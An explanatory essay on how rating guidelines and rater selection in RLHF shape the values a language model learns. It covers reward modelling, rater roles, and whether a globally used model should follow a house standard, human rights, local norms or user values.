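# Rating guidelines for training language models, and whose cultural norms they encode

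## What rating guidelines are and how a written rule becomes a reward

Rating guidelines are the written instructions that a company gives to the people who judge its language model's answers. These raters read a user's question, compare two or more answers, and record which one is better under the guidelines. The company then trains the model on their judgments so that it gives more answers of the kind they preferred. Some papers call the guidelines annotation guidelines or labeling instructions, and call the raters annotators or labelers.

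Companies need raters because a language model first learns to predict the next words in an enormous body of text, and at that stage it reproduces whatever the text contains, including insults and prejudice. To correct this, most developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls the dominant technique. It suits qualities that people recognize easily but struggle to define in a formula, such as tact. Some companies also publish a behavior document, a top-level account of how the model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. The rating guideline is more practical because it is written for a person choosing between two answers on a screen.

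People in different societies would often make that choice differently. Suppose a user has been offered a job abroad, but their father can no longer live alone, and they ask the model whether to accept the offer. Answer A puts the user's own plans first, weighing the career prospects and suggesting ways to arrange care from a distance. Answer B puts duty to the father first and advises the user to look for work close to home. The guideline contains the rule "prefer the answer that respects the user's autonomy". Many raters would take that as an instruction to choose A.

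### What a guideline contains

Most guidelines define their key terms, set out a rating scale, rank the criteria, and give worked examples and advice on edge cases. A short specimen, also invented, could look like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Definition | "Autonomy" means the user's right to decide about their own life. An answer respects it when it helps the user act on the user's own goals. |
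| Rating scale | A much better; A slightly better; about equal; B slightly better; B much better. |
| Order of priority | Safety, then accuracy, then autonomy, then tone. Use a lower criterion only when the answers tie on every criterion above it. |
| Worked example | A user wants to leave medical school and train as a cook. Prefer an answer that compares costs and prospects to one that urges the user to finish for the parents' sake. |
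| Edge case | If the user's plan would leave a child or a dependent adult in danger, treat the question as one of safety. |

The edge case could reverse the result for the father. If he would be in danger alone, safety outranks autonomy and the rater should probably choose B. If a daughter lives next door, A is again the better choice, but the user may not have mentioned her, so the rater has to use discretion and guess. The worked example's writer also assumes that the parents' wishes are outside pressure on the user, when some users would count pleasing their parents among their own goals.

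*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) compares the instructions behind a range of published models and datasets. For WebGPT, a model that searched the web before answering, OpenAI gave raters a list of criteria in descending order of priority. One was the amount of irrelevant information, which raters could move up the list in extreme cases. In its guidelines for rating book summaries, OpenAI even told raters to favor the present tense. DeepMind told raters of GopherCite, another question-answering model, that "answers which make you read less are better", though not every reader shares that preference.

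### Search manuals and moderation rulebooks

Search engines used human raters before chatbots did. Google employs about 16,000 of them on contract and uses their scores to test and train its rankings, according to Rijo's *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2026). No single rating moves a page up or down. The raters' manual, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), is more than 180 pages long. It defines words as basic as "webpage" and gives five named levels of page quality, from Lowest to Highest, and five more for how well a result meets the searcher's need. Google tells raters to set aside their personal opinions, religious beliefs and political views, and to "represent the cultural standards of your rating locale". Until December 2019, the heading over this passage was "Raters Must Represent the User", according to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality guidelines update emphasizes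 users of diverse backgrounds*. The heading now refers to people in the rater's locale.

Social media companies instead wrote one rulebook for the world, though they started with little written guidance. Facebook's early moderators, many of them recent college graduates in the San Francisco Bay Area, took down whatever gave them a bad gut feeling. In 2009 the company's written guidance was about a page long and listed things to delete, including Hitler and naked people. YouTube's moderators had a one-page list in mid-2006 and a six-page booklet a few months later.

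Such loose guidance works while moderators and users have similar backgrounds. It stopped working as posts multiplied, users joined from more countries, and Facebook opened moderation offices in Dublin and Hyderabad. Dave Willner, who wrote most of Facebook's first detailed rules in 2009, wanted every moderator to make the same decision about a given post. To illustrate, he said a company has to tell moderators to delete photos with orange hats rather than photos of ugly clothes. The first draft had roughly 15,000 words, and by 2018 the internal rulebook exceeded eighty pages.

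Lawyers distinguish between standards and rules. "Don't drive too fast" is a standard, and a limit of sixty-five miles per hour is a rule. People can adapt a standard to circumstances, but they must already agree on what it means. An outsider can apply a rule without that shared understanding, but the rule will miss some cases and fit others badly. Around 2010, Facebook gave a new team of moderators in India a document that contained both. It listed observable features that made a photo too sexual, then ended with an instruction to remove anything else that felt sexual or pornographic. Within a day or two, the team was wrongly removing pictures of open-mouth kissing. The moderators had applied Facebook's norms when they followed the specific items, but they had used their own norms to interpret the final instruction.

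Facebook had a practical reason to use one set of rules for all its users. They met in shared forums, and if a Greek user insulted Atatürk and a Turkish user reported it, the company could not say which country's rules applied. The rules it chose drew heavily on American ideas about free speech. A conversation with a chatbot usually involves only one user, so this reason for a single set of rules is weaker for chatbots.

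### From the rating to the reward

RLHF begins with a prompt, such as the question about the father. The model produces two answers, and a rater following the guideline marks A as better. The company stores the prompt, both answers and the rater's choice. If several people rated the same pair, it combines their choices, for instance by majority vote. Many thousands of these records make up the preference data.

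This record shows which answer the rater chose, but usually not why. If A was also longer or warmer in tone than B, the record doesn't show whether the rater chose it for that or for its respect for autonomy. Kirk and colleagues point out that the problem is worse when the guideline is only to pick the better answer, because raters may then rely on shortcuts such as length.

The company next trains a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two answers. The usual link between scores and ratings is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

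P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

The probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 percent. If A scores one point higher, it is 73 percent, rising to 88 percent for two points and 95 percent for three. Adding ten points to both scores does not change the probability, so a score has meaning only in comparison with another.

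Training uses the formula in reverse, finding scores that fit the known ratings. If eight raters in ten prefer A, the best-fitting scores put A ahead by the natural logarithm of 8/2, about 1.39 points. If the raters split evenly, the best-fitting gap is zero. The training program cannot set each gap separately, because one reward model has to fit all the ratings, so it adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible overall. For each pair, it computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the rater chose an answer that was already two points ahead. If the chosen answer was two points behind, the penalty is about 2.13 and the correction is much larger.

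The reward model can also score answers that no rater has seen. After enough choices like A over B, it will tend to score answers higher when they favor the user's own plans in other matters too, such as marriage or choosing a degree.

In the last step the language model writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Optimizing the score alone can produce text that scores well and reads badly, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The quantity to maximize is then, on average,

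r(answer) - β × log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer))

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, π_ref is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Nobody consults the guideline at this stage. The scores already reflect how the raters interpreted the rule about autonomy.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), an increasingly popular alternative, replaces the reward model's score with a quantity computed from the language model's own probabilities. It substitutes β × log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) for r(A) in the Bradley-Terry formula, does the same for B, and trains the language model directly on the recorded pairs. As Coyne notes, DPO leaves out both the reward model and the reinforcement learning but still trains on human preference data. A developer who switches to it therefore has the same decisions to make about rules and raters.

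### Who does the rating in 2026

AI judges, language models that read the rules and rate answers in a person's place, now do much of the rating, but companies still use human raters. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a September report for the news site 404 Media, described hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI and rate and critique the replies. Internal documents showed them training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. Anthropic confirmed to the site that it also uses human review. The following week, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors.

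The contractors may not use AI for this work, and some have lost their jobs for doing so. One person who had rated for various AI companies told Cox about choosing answers at random or picking the worst on purpose. This is a single anonymous account, and nobody knows how common the practice is, but the Bradley-Terry formula shows how random ratings would affect the scores. If 80 percent of careful raters prefer answer A and a quarter of all ratings are coin flips, A's share falls to 72.5 percent and its lead in the scores shrinks from 1.39 points to 0.97. The reward model would then favor A more weakly than the careful raters do.

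### Why "harmless" is not yet a rule

The line about autonomy is a value specification, meaning a statement of what a system should treat as better or worse that is precise enough to train on. Raters who choose A because of this line rank a career above a duty to a parent, even though the line mentions neither. The company then trains the model on that ranking.

Developers state many of their aims in imprecise terms. The broadest is "alignment", the field's term for making AI systems behave as people want. Kirk and colleagues liken it to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a term with no fixed meaning that different groups can all support because each gives it its own meaning. Hardly anyone objects to a model "aligned with human values", but disagreement starts when somebody has to write the guideline and hire the raters. Kirk and colleagues argue that choosing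 values at that point means choosing whose values to follow.

"Harmless" is narrower, but most of its meaning still has to be decided. In one Anthropic study, the researchers declined to define "harmful", which they called "a complex and subjective concept", and relied on the raters' judgment. Another Anthropic team mostly let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" themselves, because it wanted to test a training method, not prescribe what the words mean. Google, by contrast, gave detailed guidance to the raters of LaMDA, an early chatbot. It based its definition of safety on the company's AI principles, but still asked raters to use their common sense.

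Kirk and colleagues think open wording suits a developer who wants to record the range of people's views, while a detailed definition suits one who wants to train a single view into the model. They ask developers to state which they are doing, and concede that even detailed guidelines never remove all disagreement. Their examples end in 2023 and come largely from research papers, so they are weak evidence of how companies write guidelines today, but the argument about undefined words does not depend on the date.

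An undefined word in the guidelines still affects training, because raters must interpret it each time they compare two responses. A rater who grew up expecting to take in an aging parent may think that respecting the user's autonomy means helping the user do right by the father, and choose B. Another rater may interpret the same sentence differently and choose A. Training then fits the reward model to whichever interpretation was more common among the raters the company hired.

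## Deciding whose judgment the raters supply

Whether that disagreement is a problem depends on what the company hired its raters to do. If it wanted them to apply its own idea of autonomy, one of the two raters made a mistake. If it wanted to find out what people think, both ratings are useful data. If it meant to let the public decide how the model behaves, the ratings are votes, and the company should not correct either of them.

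Coyne calls these roles extension, evidence and authority. All three appear in published work on RLHF, but developers seldom state which one they intend. The choice affects which raters a company should hire, what it should ask them, and how it should check and combine their answers.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Under extension, raters judge answers on behalf of the designers, who don't have time to judge them all. A rater tries to predict how the designers would judge an answer, and the designers can overrule ratings they disagree with.

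When designers treat ratings as evidence, they rely on raters to tell them something they don't already know. It may be a fact about the world, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or about a community, such as whether its members find a word offensive. Designers would be irrational to ignore good evidence, but they still decide how to act on it.

If the raters are treated as an authority, their ratings bind the designers to some degree because of who the raters are. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature", which can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. A single rater lacks this authority, but Coyne argues that a group could acquire it if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the company agrees to follow its judgments. One objection is that the company pays the raters and writes their instructions. Coyne replies that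 governments also create independent agencies and then don't interfere with them. The comparison works only if the company doesn't interfere either, and usually no law protects raters from an employer who dislikes their results.

For the question about the father, the roles lead to different instructions:

| Role | Question for the rater | Whom to hire | How to check | How to combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
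| Extension | "Our policy is to respect the user's autonomy. Which answer fits it better?" | People who judge as the designers do | Gold labels, inter-rater agreement | Majority vote |
| Evidence of a fact | "Given what you know about elder care, which answer describes the father's options more accurately?" | People with relevant expertise | Inter-rater agreement | Majority vote |
| Evidence of a community's view | "Which answer would most people in your community think is better advice?" | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Not by gold labels or agreement | Keep the percentages |
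| Authority | "As a representative of the public, which answer do you think the system should give?" | A random, representative sample | Not by gold labels or agreement | A fair procedure, often majority rule |

One person could honestly give different answers to these questions. A rater might think a chatbot shouldn't press anyone to stay near an ailing parent, even though nearly all of the rater's neighbors expect children to do so. This rater would choose A when asked which answer fits the policy, B when asked for the neighbors' view, and A when asked to answer as a representative of the public. A rater who sees only "Which answer is better?" has to guess which question the company is asking.

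Gold labels, the answer key that designers write to test raters, measure how well a rater predicts the designers' verdicts. They don't help find out what a community thinks, because the community may disagree with the designers. High agreement among raters isn't a sign of quality for this purpose either, because if a community is divided over what children owe their parents, accurate ratings will be divided too.

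The case for a majority vote on facts comes from Condorcet's jury theorem. If five raters judge independently and each is right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right about 84 percent of the time. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, their majority is right about 32 percent of the time. Voting therefore helps only when raters know enough about the subject to be right more often than not. When the aim is to learn a community's view, a 60 to 40 split is the finding, and reporting only the majority's answer would leave it out.

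### Which roles can go together

Coyne calls it "flatly inconsistent" to treat raters as both an extension of the company and an authority. A company that uses raters as an extension of itself picks people who agree with it, trains them on worked examples and overrules them when they stray. Each step removes some of the independence that would give their votes authority. If the company dismisses raters who keep choosing B, a later majority for A mostly reflects which raters it kept.

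Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because raters predict the designers' view under the first and report the facts under the second. They don't conflict when the designers themselves want to follow the community's standards. Raters then predict the designers' verdict by reporting what the community thinks, so the company should hire people who know the community.

Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne borrows the philosopher David Estlund's example of a jury. People have reason to accept its verdict both because juries tend to get the facts right and because the jurors were citizens chosen at random.

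### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose raters in 2022

Two early studies of RLHF, published within weeks of each other, took very different approaches. In one, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI produced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. They wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They had written the raters' instructions and answered their questions about edge cases in a chat room.

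Coyne treats the remark as a clear case of extension. But the remark comes from a longer list, in which the team named the raters' own preferences first and also included the customers whose prompts it used. The team added that it did not claim any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

The hiring process fits Coyne's reading better. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after putting candidates through four tests:

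- Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
- They ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
- They wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- They stated for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire contractors by demographic group, so it asked this instead.

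The researchers looked for about 75 percent agreement on the flags and rankings and a writing score of 6, but they treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice by judgment. Nineteen of the raters later answered a voluntary survey, which included their nationality:

| Nationality | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Filipino | 22% |
| Bangladeshi | 22% |
| American | 17% |
| Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan, Zimbabwean | 5% each |

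The survey is so small that 5 percent is one person. The table is also a poor guide to whose norms shaped the model. Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up 44 percent of the respondents, but they had passed tests of agreement with OpenAI's researchers. If the company wants raters to apply its own judgment, a rater's nationality matters only to the extent that it makes that judgment harder for the rater to predict.

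The screening may have had less effect than it seems. The raters who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a second group from the same vendors that was not screened. But only about 1 percent of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for a moral judgment, so these figures are weak evidence about questions like the one about the father. Most comparisons also had just one rater, so OpenAI usually had no record of whether another would have disagreed.

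Anthropic's is the study in which raters mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues recruited US residents on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They identified about 20 people who had produced some 80 percent of the data and chose whom to keep by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They did not select for agreement, and on average these raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

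The raters were a small group living in one country and selected for how well they wrote, though the team hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd" and Coyne classes the study under evidence. In a survey of 28 regular raters, 19 described themselves as white. The researchers had also tried workers from other countries and found the quality considerably lower, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. The ratings are therefore poor evidence of what people around the world would call helpful.

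Anthropic gave the raters a page of worked examples, with instructions that the assistant should always be polite and friendly and never condone obviously bad or illegal behavior. Staff also discussed difficult cases with the regular raters on Slack. The company considered gold labels and agreement checks but found them unsuitable for open-ended conversations. Raters who raised harder topics often got lower agreement scores, so selecting for agreement could have favored those who kept to easy ones.

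### Self-defeat, fragmentation and misattribution

Coyne describes three ways a company can go wrong by confusing the roles. One is self-defeat, which occurs when parts of the process work against each other. Anthropic's Slack channel is a minor example, because the study had set out to collect independent judgments and the staff's advice made them less independent. Coyne also criticizes OpenAI for asking candidates which groups' sensitivities they understood while screening them for agreement with its researchers. This criticism is less convincing, because OpenAI said it wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. That seems to fall under Coyne's own exception for designers who want to follow other people's standards.

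Fragmentation occurs when the instructions are so vague that raters answer different questions. OpenAI asked its raters to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without making clear whose idea of harm to use. Suppose 100 raters compare the answers about the father. Forty apply company policy, and 36 of them choose A. The other 60 give their own opinion, and 24 of them choose A. Overall, 60 percent choose A, which reflects neither the 90 percent among those applying the policy nor the 40 percent among those giving their own opinion.

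Misattribution occurs when a company misdescribes its process. It might screen raters for agreement with its designers and then tell a user who complains about answer A that people from thirty countries preferred it. Coyne calls this a kind of "responsibility laundering", because the public may blame the raters for a decision the company made. It is the hardest of the three failures for outsiders to detect, since they would need to know how the company selected and instructed its raters.

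### How the question changes the answer

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a related distinction before chatbots trained with RLHF were common. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one belief set out in the guidelines. In descriptive annotation, they give their own views, much as they would in a survey. Prescriptive annotation is close to Coyne's extension, and descriptive annotation is close to evidence about a community, but neither gives raters authority over the result.

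The prescriptive approach, like the detailed definitions that Kirk and colleagues discuss, suits a company that wants its model to reflect a single view, and the descriptive approach suits one that wants the range of views. When raters disagree under prescriptive guidelines, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap. If the company publishes the guidelines, outsiders can read them and object. Descriptive annotation takes many raters. One study of toxic language that Röttger and colleagues cite used 641 raters for 15 texts. It can also be hard to tell a real difference of opinion from a careless rating.

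To compare the approaches, the researchers split 60 people in the UK into three groups of 20 and asked them all to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group gave personal opinions, another applied detailed guidelines, and a control group received only a one-sentence definition of hate speech. The researchers measured agreement as a percentage and with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

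| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The researchers deliberately picked posts that had split earlier raters, so agreement on ordinary posts would probably be higher, but the comparison between groups is still informative. People with the short definition disagreed about as much as people giving their own opinions, and largely about the same posts. A one-line rule such as "respect the user's autonomy" may leave raters relying on their own views just as much. The high agreement in the guideline group shows that its members applied the same rules, but those rules could still be wrong.

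Even with detailed guidelines, a company usually can't tell which one a rater relied on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record the relevant guideline with each label. A rater who chose B would then have to record whether the reason was the father's safety or a different understanding of autonomy.

Surveys raise a different problem, because people often answer questions on which they have no settled opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that raters' inconsistency was systematic rather than random. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. Removing them makes sense if their answers are meant as evidence, but it is harder to defend if the answers are votes, since citizens keep the right to vote even when their views are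 inconsistent.

Companies can also get different verdicts by asking raters about the features a rule bans instead of the rule itself. For *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four imaginary codes covering office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code banned three features. The pet code, for example, excluded dogs that were large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking. The researchers recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada. Each code had 2,000 items, and every item received 20 judgments under each condition.

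Some participants reported only whether each of three features was present, without seeing the code. The researchers counted a violation whenever a participant reported any of the three. Other participants read the code and judged directly whether the item broke it. The two methods should logically agree, but asking about features produced more violations. The share of participants finding a violation differed by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and pets. The difference was statistically significant for 3.5 percent of comments and 37.8 percent of meals.

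The researchers then told people in the features group what the judgment was for, such as whether clothes could be worn in an office, but a gap remained. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could harm somebody. Models trained on the feature answers were harsher than the people who had judged violations directly. Training on those answers reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training labels did.

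This is a drawback of the orange-hat method that Facebook used to make its moderators consistent. If a guideline replaced "respects the user's autonomy" with a checklist item such as "pressures the user to put family first", raters might tick that item for answer B more often than they would say that B fails to respect the user. The experiment used yes-or-no verdicts on simple items, so the size of the effect for comparisons between chatbot answers is unknown.

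### Using different roles for different qualities

Coyne advises splitting the rating task and choosing the raters' role in each part. Designers would decide style because the product is theirs, perhaps using evidence about what customers like. Raters would supply evidence of community standards for offensiveness and evidence of the facts for factual accuracy. They would have authority over political controversies, because reasonable people disagree and the public has a stake in the outcome.

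The advice works best for factual accuracy, provided the raters have the expertise. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken web links. Style is less straightforward. A company can reasonably choose between an excited and a neutral tone, but Coyne also says that whether a tone is "culturally appropriate" depends on community standards. Brisk advice about a father's care could seem efficient to one user and cold to another, so designers can't settle every question of tone alone.

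A company that learns that 30 percent of a community finds an expression offensive still has to decide whether its model should avoid it. Coyne's example of a political controversy is whether a model should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. The result is a fact, so no panel should vote on it. A panel could reasonably help decide only whether the model should discuss the result, and the company would first have to choose whether to draw that panel from Americans or from users everywhere.

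The father's question doesn't fit neatly under any of these headings. Experts can check the claims about care, and a survey can show what a community expects of children, but neither settles whether the career or the father should come first. When a question has no independent standard, Coyne rules out evidence, which leaves extension or authority. The company then has to impose its own view or accept the view of some public.

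Some experimental evidence supports asking raters to judge helpfulness and safety separately. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), which studied a training method that scores the two separately, raters agreed 69.0 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety, compared with 61.7 percent when they gave a single overall preference. The method also lets developers adjust the balance between the two qualities during training, so developers take over a decision that raters make implicitly when they give an overall preference.

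How the developer weights the scores can determine which response wins. Suppose response A leads by 1 point on a score for autonomy, and response B leads by 1.5 points on a score for what the community considers good advice. With equal weights, B wins by half a point. If the developer doubles the weight on autonomy, A wins by half a point, even though the raters' judgments haven't changed.

Coyne accepts that somebody must set the weights, but argues that any single reward already contains them, whether or not the developer chose them openly, and that the weighing could itself be a matter for extension, evidence or authority. Somebody must still decide who does the weighing, and by default that is the company. OpenAI's researchers made the choice themselves for InstructGPT. They told raters to prioritize helpfulness when producing the training data, but in the final evaluation to prioritize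 truthfulness and harmlessness, which Ouyang and colleagues described as "what we really care about".

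## Deciding which norms a global model should follow

Whoever sets those weights needs a standard for choosing them. A company with users in most countries has to decide whose norms its model will follow on questions such as what children owe their parents. Writers on AI ethics have proposed five main answers, and each treats the question about the father differently.

| Answer | Norms that decide | Likely result for the father's question |
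|---|---|---|
| House standard | The developer's, for all users | A, if the company ranks autonomy first |
| Shared core | A few norms acceptable across cultures | No leaving the father in danger, but otherwise no verdict |
| Local norms | Those of the user's country or community | B where most people expect children to provide care, A elsewhere |
| The user's own values | The user's, within limits | Whichever answer fits what the user cares about |
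| Fair procedure | Rules that people would accept on fair terms | Depends on the procedure |

Critics who draw on the history of colonialism object to the whole list, because powerful companies and countries drew it up.

### What moral disagreement proves

People debating these answers often conflate three claims: that norms differ between societies, that no norm is correct for every culture, and that outsiders should not impose their norms. Surveys can confirm the first. The second is a form of moral relativism, and the third is itself a moral rule. If families disagree about what children owe their parents, it doesn't follow that nobody is right, and even if nobody were right, it wouldn't follow that a developer must not take a side.

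The philosopher James Rachels argued that moral disagreement doesn't prove relativism. Some societies have believed that the earth is flat, but it doesn't follow that the earth has no true shape. Societies can also disagree because their circumstances differ. Two societies may both think that children should see their parents cared for, while only one of them has pensions and nursing homes. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) distinguish these differences in how people can live up to a value from differences in how they interpret and rank it. People may settle a dispute about means once they understand each other's circumstances, but they can still disagree about whether a parent should come before a career, however much they learn.

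A better argument for relativism draws on J. L. Mackie, who held in 1977 that the variety of moral codes is easier to explain if people absorb them from their way of life than if they are all trying to perceive the same moral truth. This makes disagreement evidence against a universal moral truth, though not proof. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, conclude more cautiously that persistent disagreement should leave people unsure whether there is a moral truth, whether it is the same for everyone, and how anyone could come to know it. A developer with these doubts can't defend a controversial rule just by calling it correct.

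Relativism also doesn't imply non-interference, because if every norm holds only within some society, so does the norm against imposing your norms on others. A society with a tradition of converting its neighbors by force would then be doing nothing wrong by its own standards. Bernard Williams made this objection in *Morality* (1972) to people who derive a universal duty of tolerance from the premise that no duty is universal.

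A person can also oppose imposing norms without being a relativist. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, points out that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not prove it to everyone else. Gabriel draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that reasonable people will continue to disagree about how to live. Building one moral doctrine into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who reasonably reject it, even if it were true. This argument rests on respect for those people, so it does not justify a majority imposing its own norms on its neighbors.

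### One house standard for everybody

The company's simplest option is to choose one set of norms and apply it to all users. People in Lagos and Lyon then get the same advice, testers have one standard to check against, and the public knows whom to blame when the advice is bad. A company also has some right to decide how its product behaves, much as a newspaper chooses its style. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue against a single standard in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, but even they accept that a chatbot representing a corporation should behave suitably for that role.

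Steingrüber and Baum conclude that an AI assistant that refuses to order meat coerces nobody as long as the user can easily buy meat through another assistant or in person. A supermarket that stocks only vegan food doesn't coerce its customers if they can go to another shop. On this view, a developer may impose a house standard, despite the usual complaint that it forces the company's values on users, as long as people have a real choice among systems with different norms. It also implies that regulators should worry most about monopolies and about systems that are all aligned in the same way.

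That choice is not equally available everywhere. Popken and Raman (2026), in *Building LLMs?*, interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries and found language models substituting for lawyers, teachers and journalists where institutions were already overstretched. Somebody who uses a chatbot because there is no lawyer can't easily go elsewhere. In a 2022 essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel argued that the use of AI systems in society's basic institutions must be publicly justified to citizens, with particular attention to the worst-off. A company can therefore claim much more freedom to choose the norms for a comedy-writing app than for a chatbot that explains court procedure to people without lawyers, as one does in Singapore's small claims tribunals.

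Whether advice is coercive may also be too narrow a test. Users are free to ignore answer A, but a company that gives millions of families the same nudge could gradually change what people expect of their children, without those families having agreed to it. The company's right to set its product's manner covers tone and length, but doesn't obviously extend to ranking careers above parents.

### A shared core drawn from human rights

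A developer that wants rules for everyone can look for norms people already share instead of relying on its own authority. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principle for different reasons and so don't have to agree about religion or philosophy. Gabriel applies the idea to human rights, which some people support because they believe life is sacred, some because they see rights as a contract between state and citizen, and some because rights have reduced suffering.

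Gabriel considers letting each society align AI with its own principles of justice, but finds that this works only up to a point. Oppressive practices can have wide support, and decent societies with different norms still come into conflict. A global technology is also hard to divide by country, as governments found when they tried to shape the internet within their borders.

The best-known list of shared norms is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948. In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) propose it as a starting point for aligning AI across cultures and respond to critics who call human rights a Western invention or a tool of empire. The drafting committee included representatives from China, Chile, the Soviet Union, Lebanon and India, and newly independent countries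 helped shape the two covenants that followed in 1966. Prabhakaran and colleagues concede that Western governments have used the language of rights for their own ends, but anti-colonial movements and Arab Spring protesters used it too. The paper uses the political scientist Jack Donnelly's phrase "relative universality" for a minimal set of protections that people in very different cultures now recognize.

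Deciding how much the list should contain is harder. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) favors basic protections, on the grounds that different religious, ethical and political arguments converge on them in practice. Gabriel writes that rights against violence and interference have broad support but leave many situations undecided, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support.

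Human rights documents don't settle the father's question. The Universal Declaration gives the user the right to leave their country and to choose their work. It gives the father a right to security in old age, but mainly as a claim on society, and it includes no duty of children to their parents. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, adopted in 1981, includes a duty to respect one's parents at all times and to maintain them in case of need. A developer who took the Universal Declaration as the core would probably lean toward A and one who took the African Charter would lean toward B, and both could truthfully say that they had followed human rights.

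Even an agreed list of principles needs interpreting, as the rule about autonomy does. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that in much preference data the principles conflict or favor neither answer. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares raters to judges, who also have to rank conflicting principles, and warns of "alignment-washing" when a list of fine principles hides how much the raters decided. On hate speech, for example, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects free expression in Article 19 and requires states to prohibit incitement to hatred in Article 20. The United States ratified the covenant with a reservation that puts its own free speech protections first. Arzberger and colleagues give the sentence "Immigrants are to blame for all our problems", which some people consider hate speech and others consider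 legitimate political complaint.

Leibo and colleagues raise a deeper doubt, taken from the political theorist Michael Walzer. People grow up with a "thick" morality, full of particular detail, rather than starting from a thin universal one and adding local customs. A breach of local custom can therefore upset them as much as an act that all cultures forbid. This seems right as a description of how people experience morality, but it doesn't defeat the case for a core, because an overlapping consensus only requires people to reach some of the same conclusions, however different the moralities they start from.

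Prabhakaran and colleagues claim only that respect for human rights is necessary for ethical AI, and say that communities can build on the list of rights for their own contexts. Companies still fall short of even that minimum. The developers Popken and Raman interviewed tested their models against their own responsible AI policies, which matched human rights instruments only in some cases. None reported evaluating harms in many countries at once.

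### Local norms, and the people they leave out

Supporters of local norms can appeal to self-determination. If a community has worked out over generations how its members should treat their parents, a company in California has no obvious standing to correct it.

Leibo and colleagues would rather see many AI systems, each customized by its community of users, than a single standard for every setting. They expect a single standard to produce a "lowest common denominator" model that pleases no one in trying to please everyone. Their argument starts from appropriateness, meaning people's sense of what to do, say or wear in a given setting. This sense differs between cultures, and between the office and the dinner table. People often can't put it into words. Most know how close to stand to a stranger, for example, but couldn't state the rule. Leibo and colleagues also reject the idea that a society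 is a group with some deep shared goal. In their view, societies hold together because they have customs and institutions for managing disputes between people who will continue to disagree.

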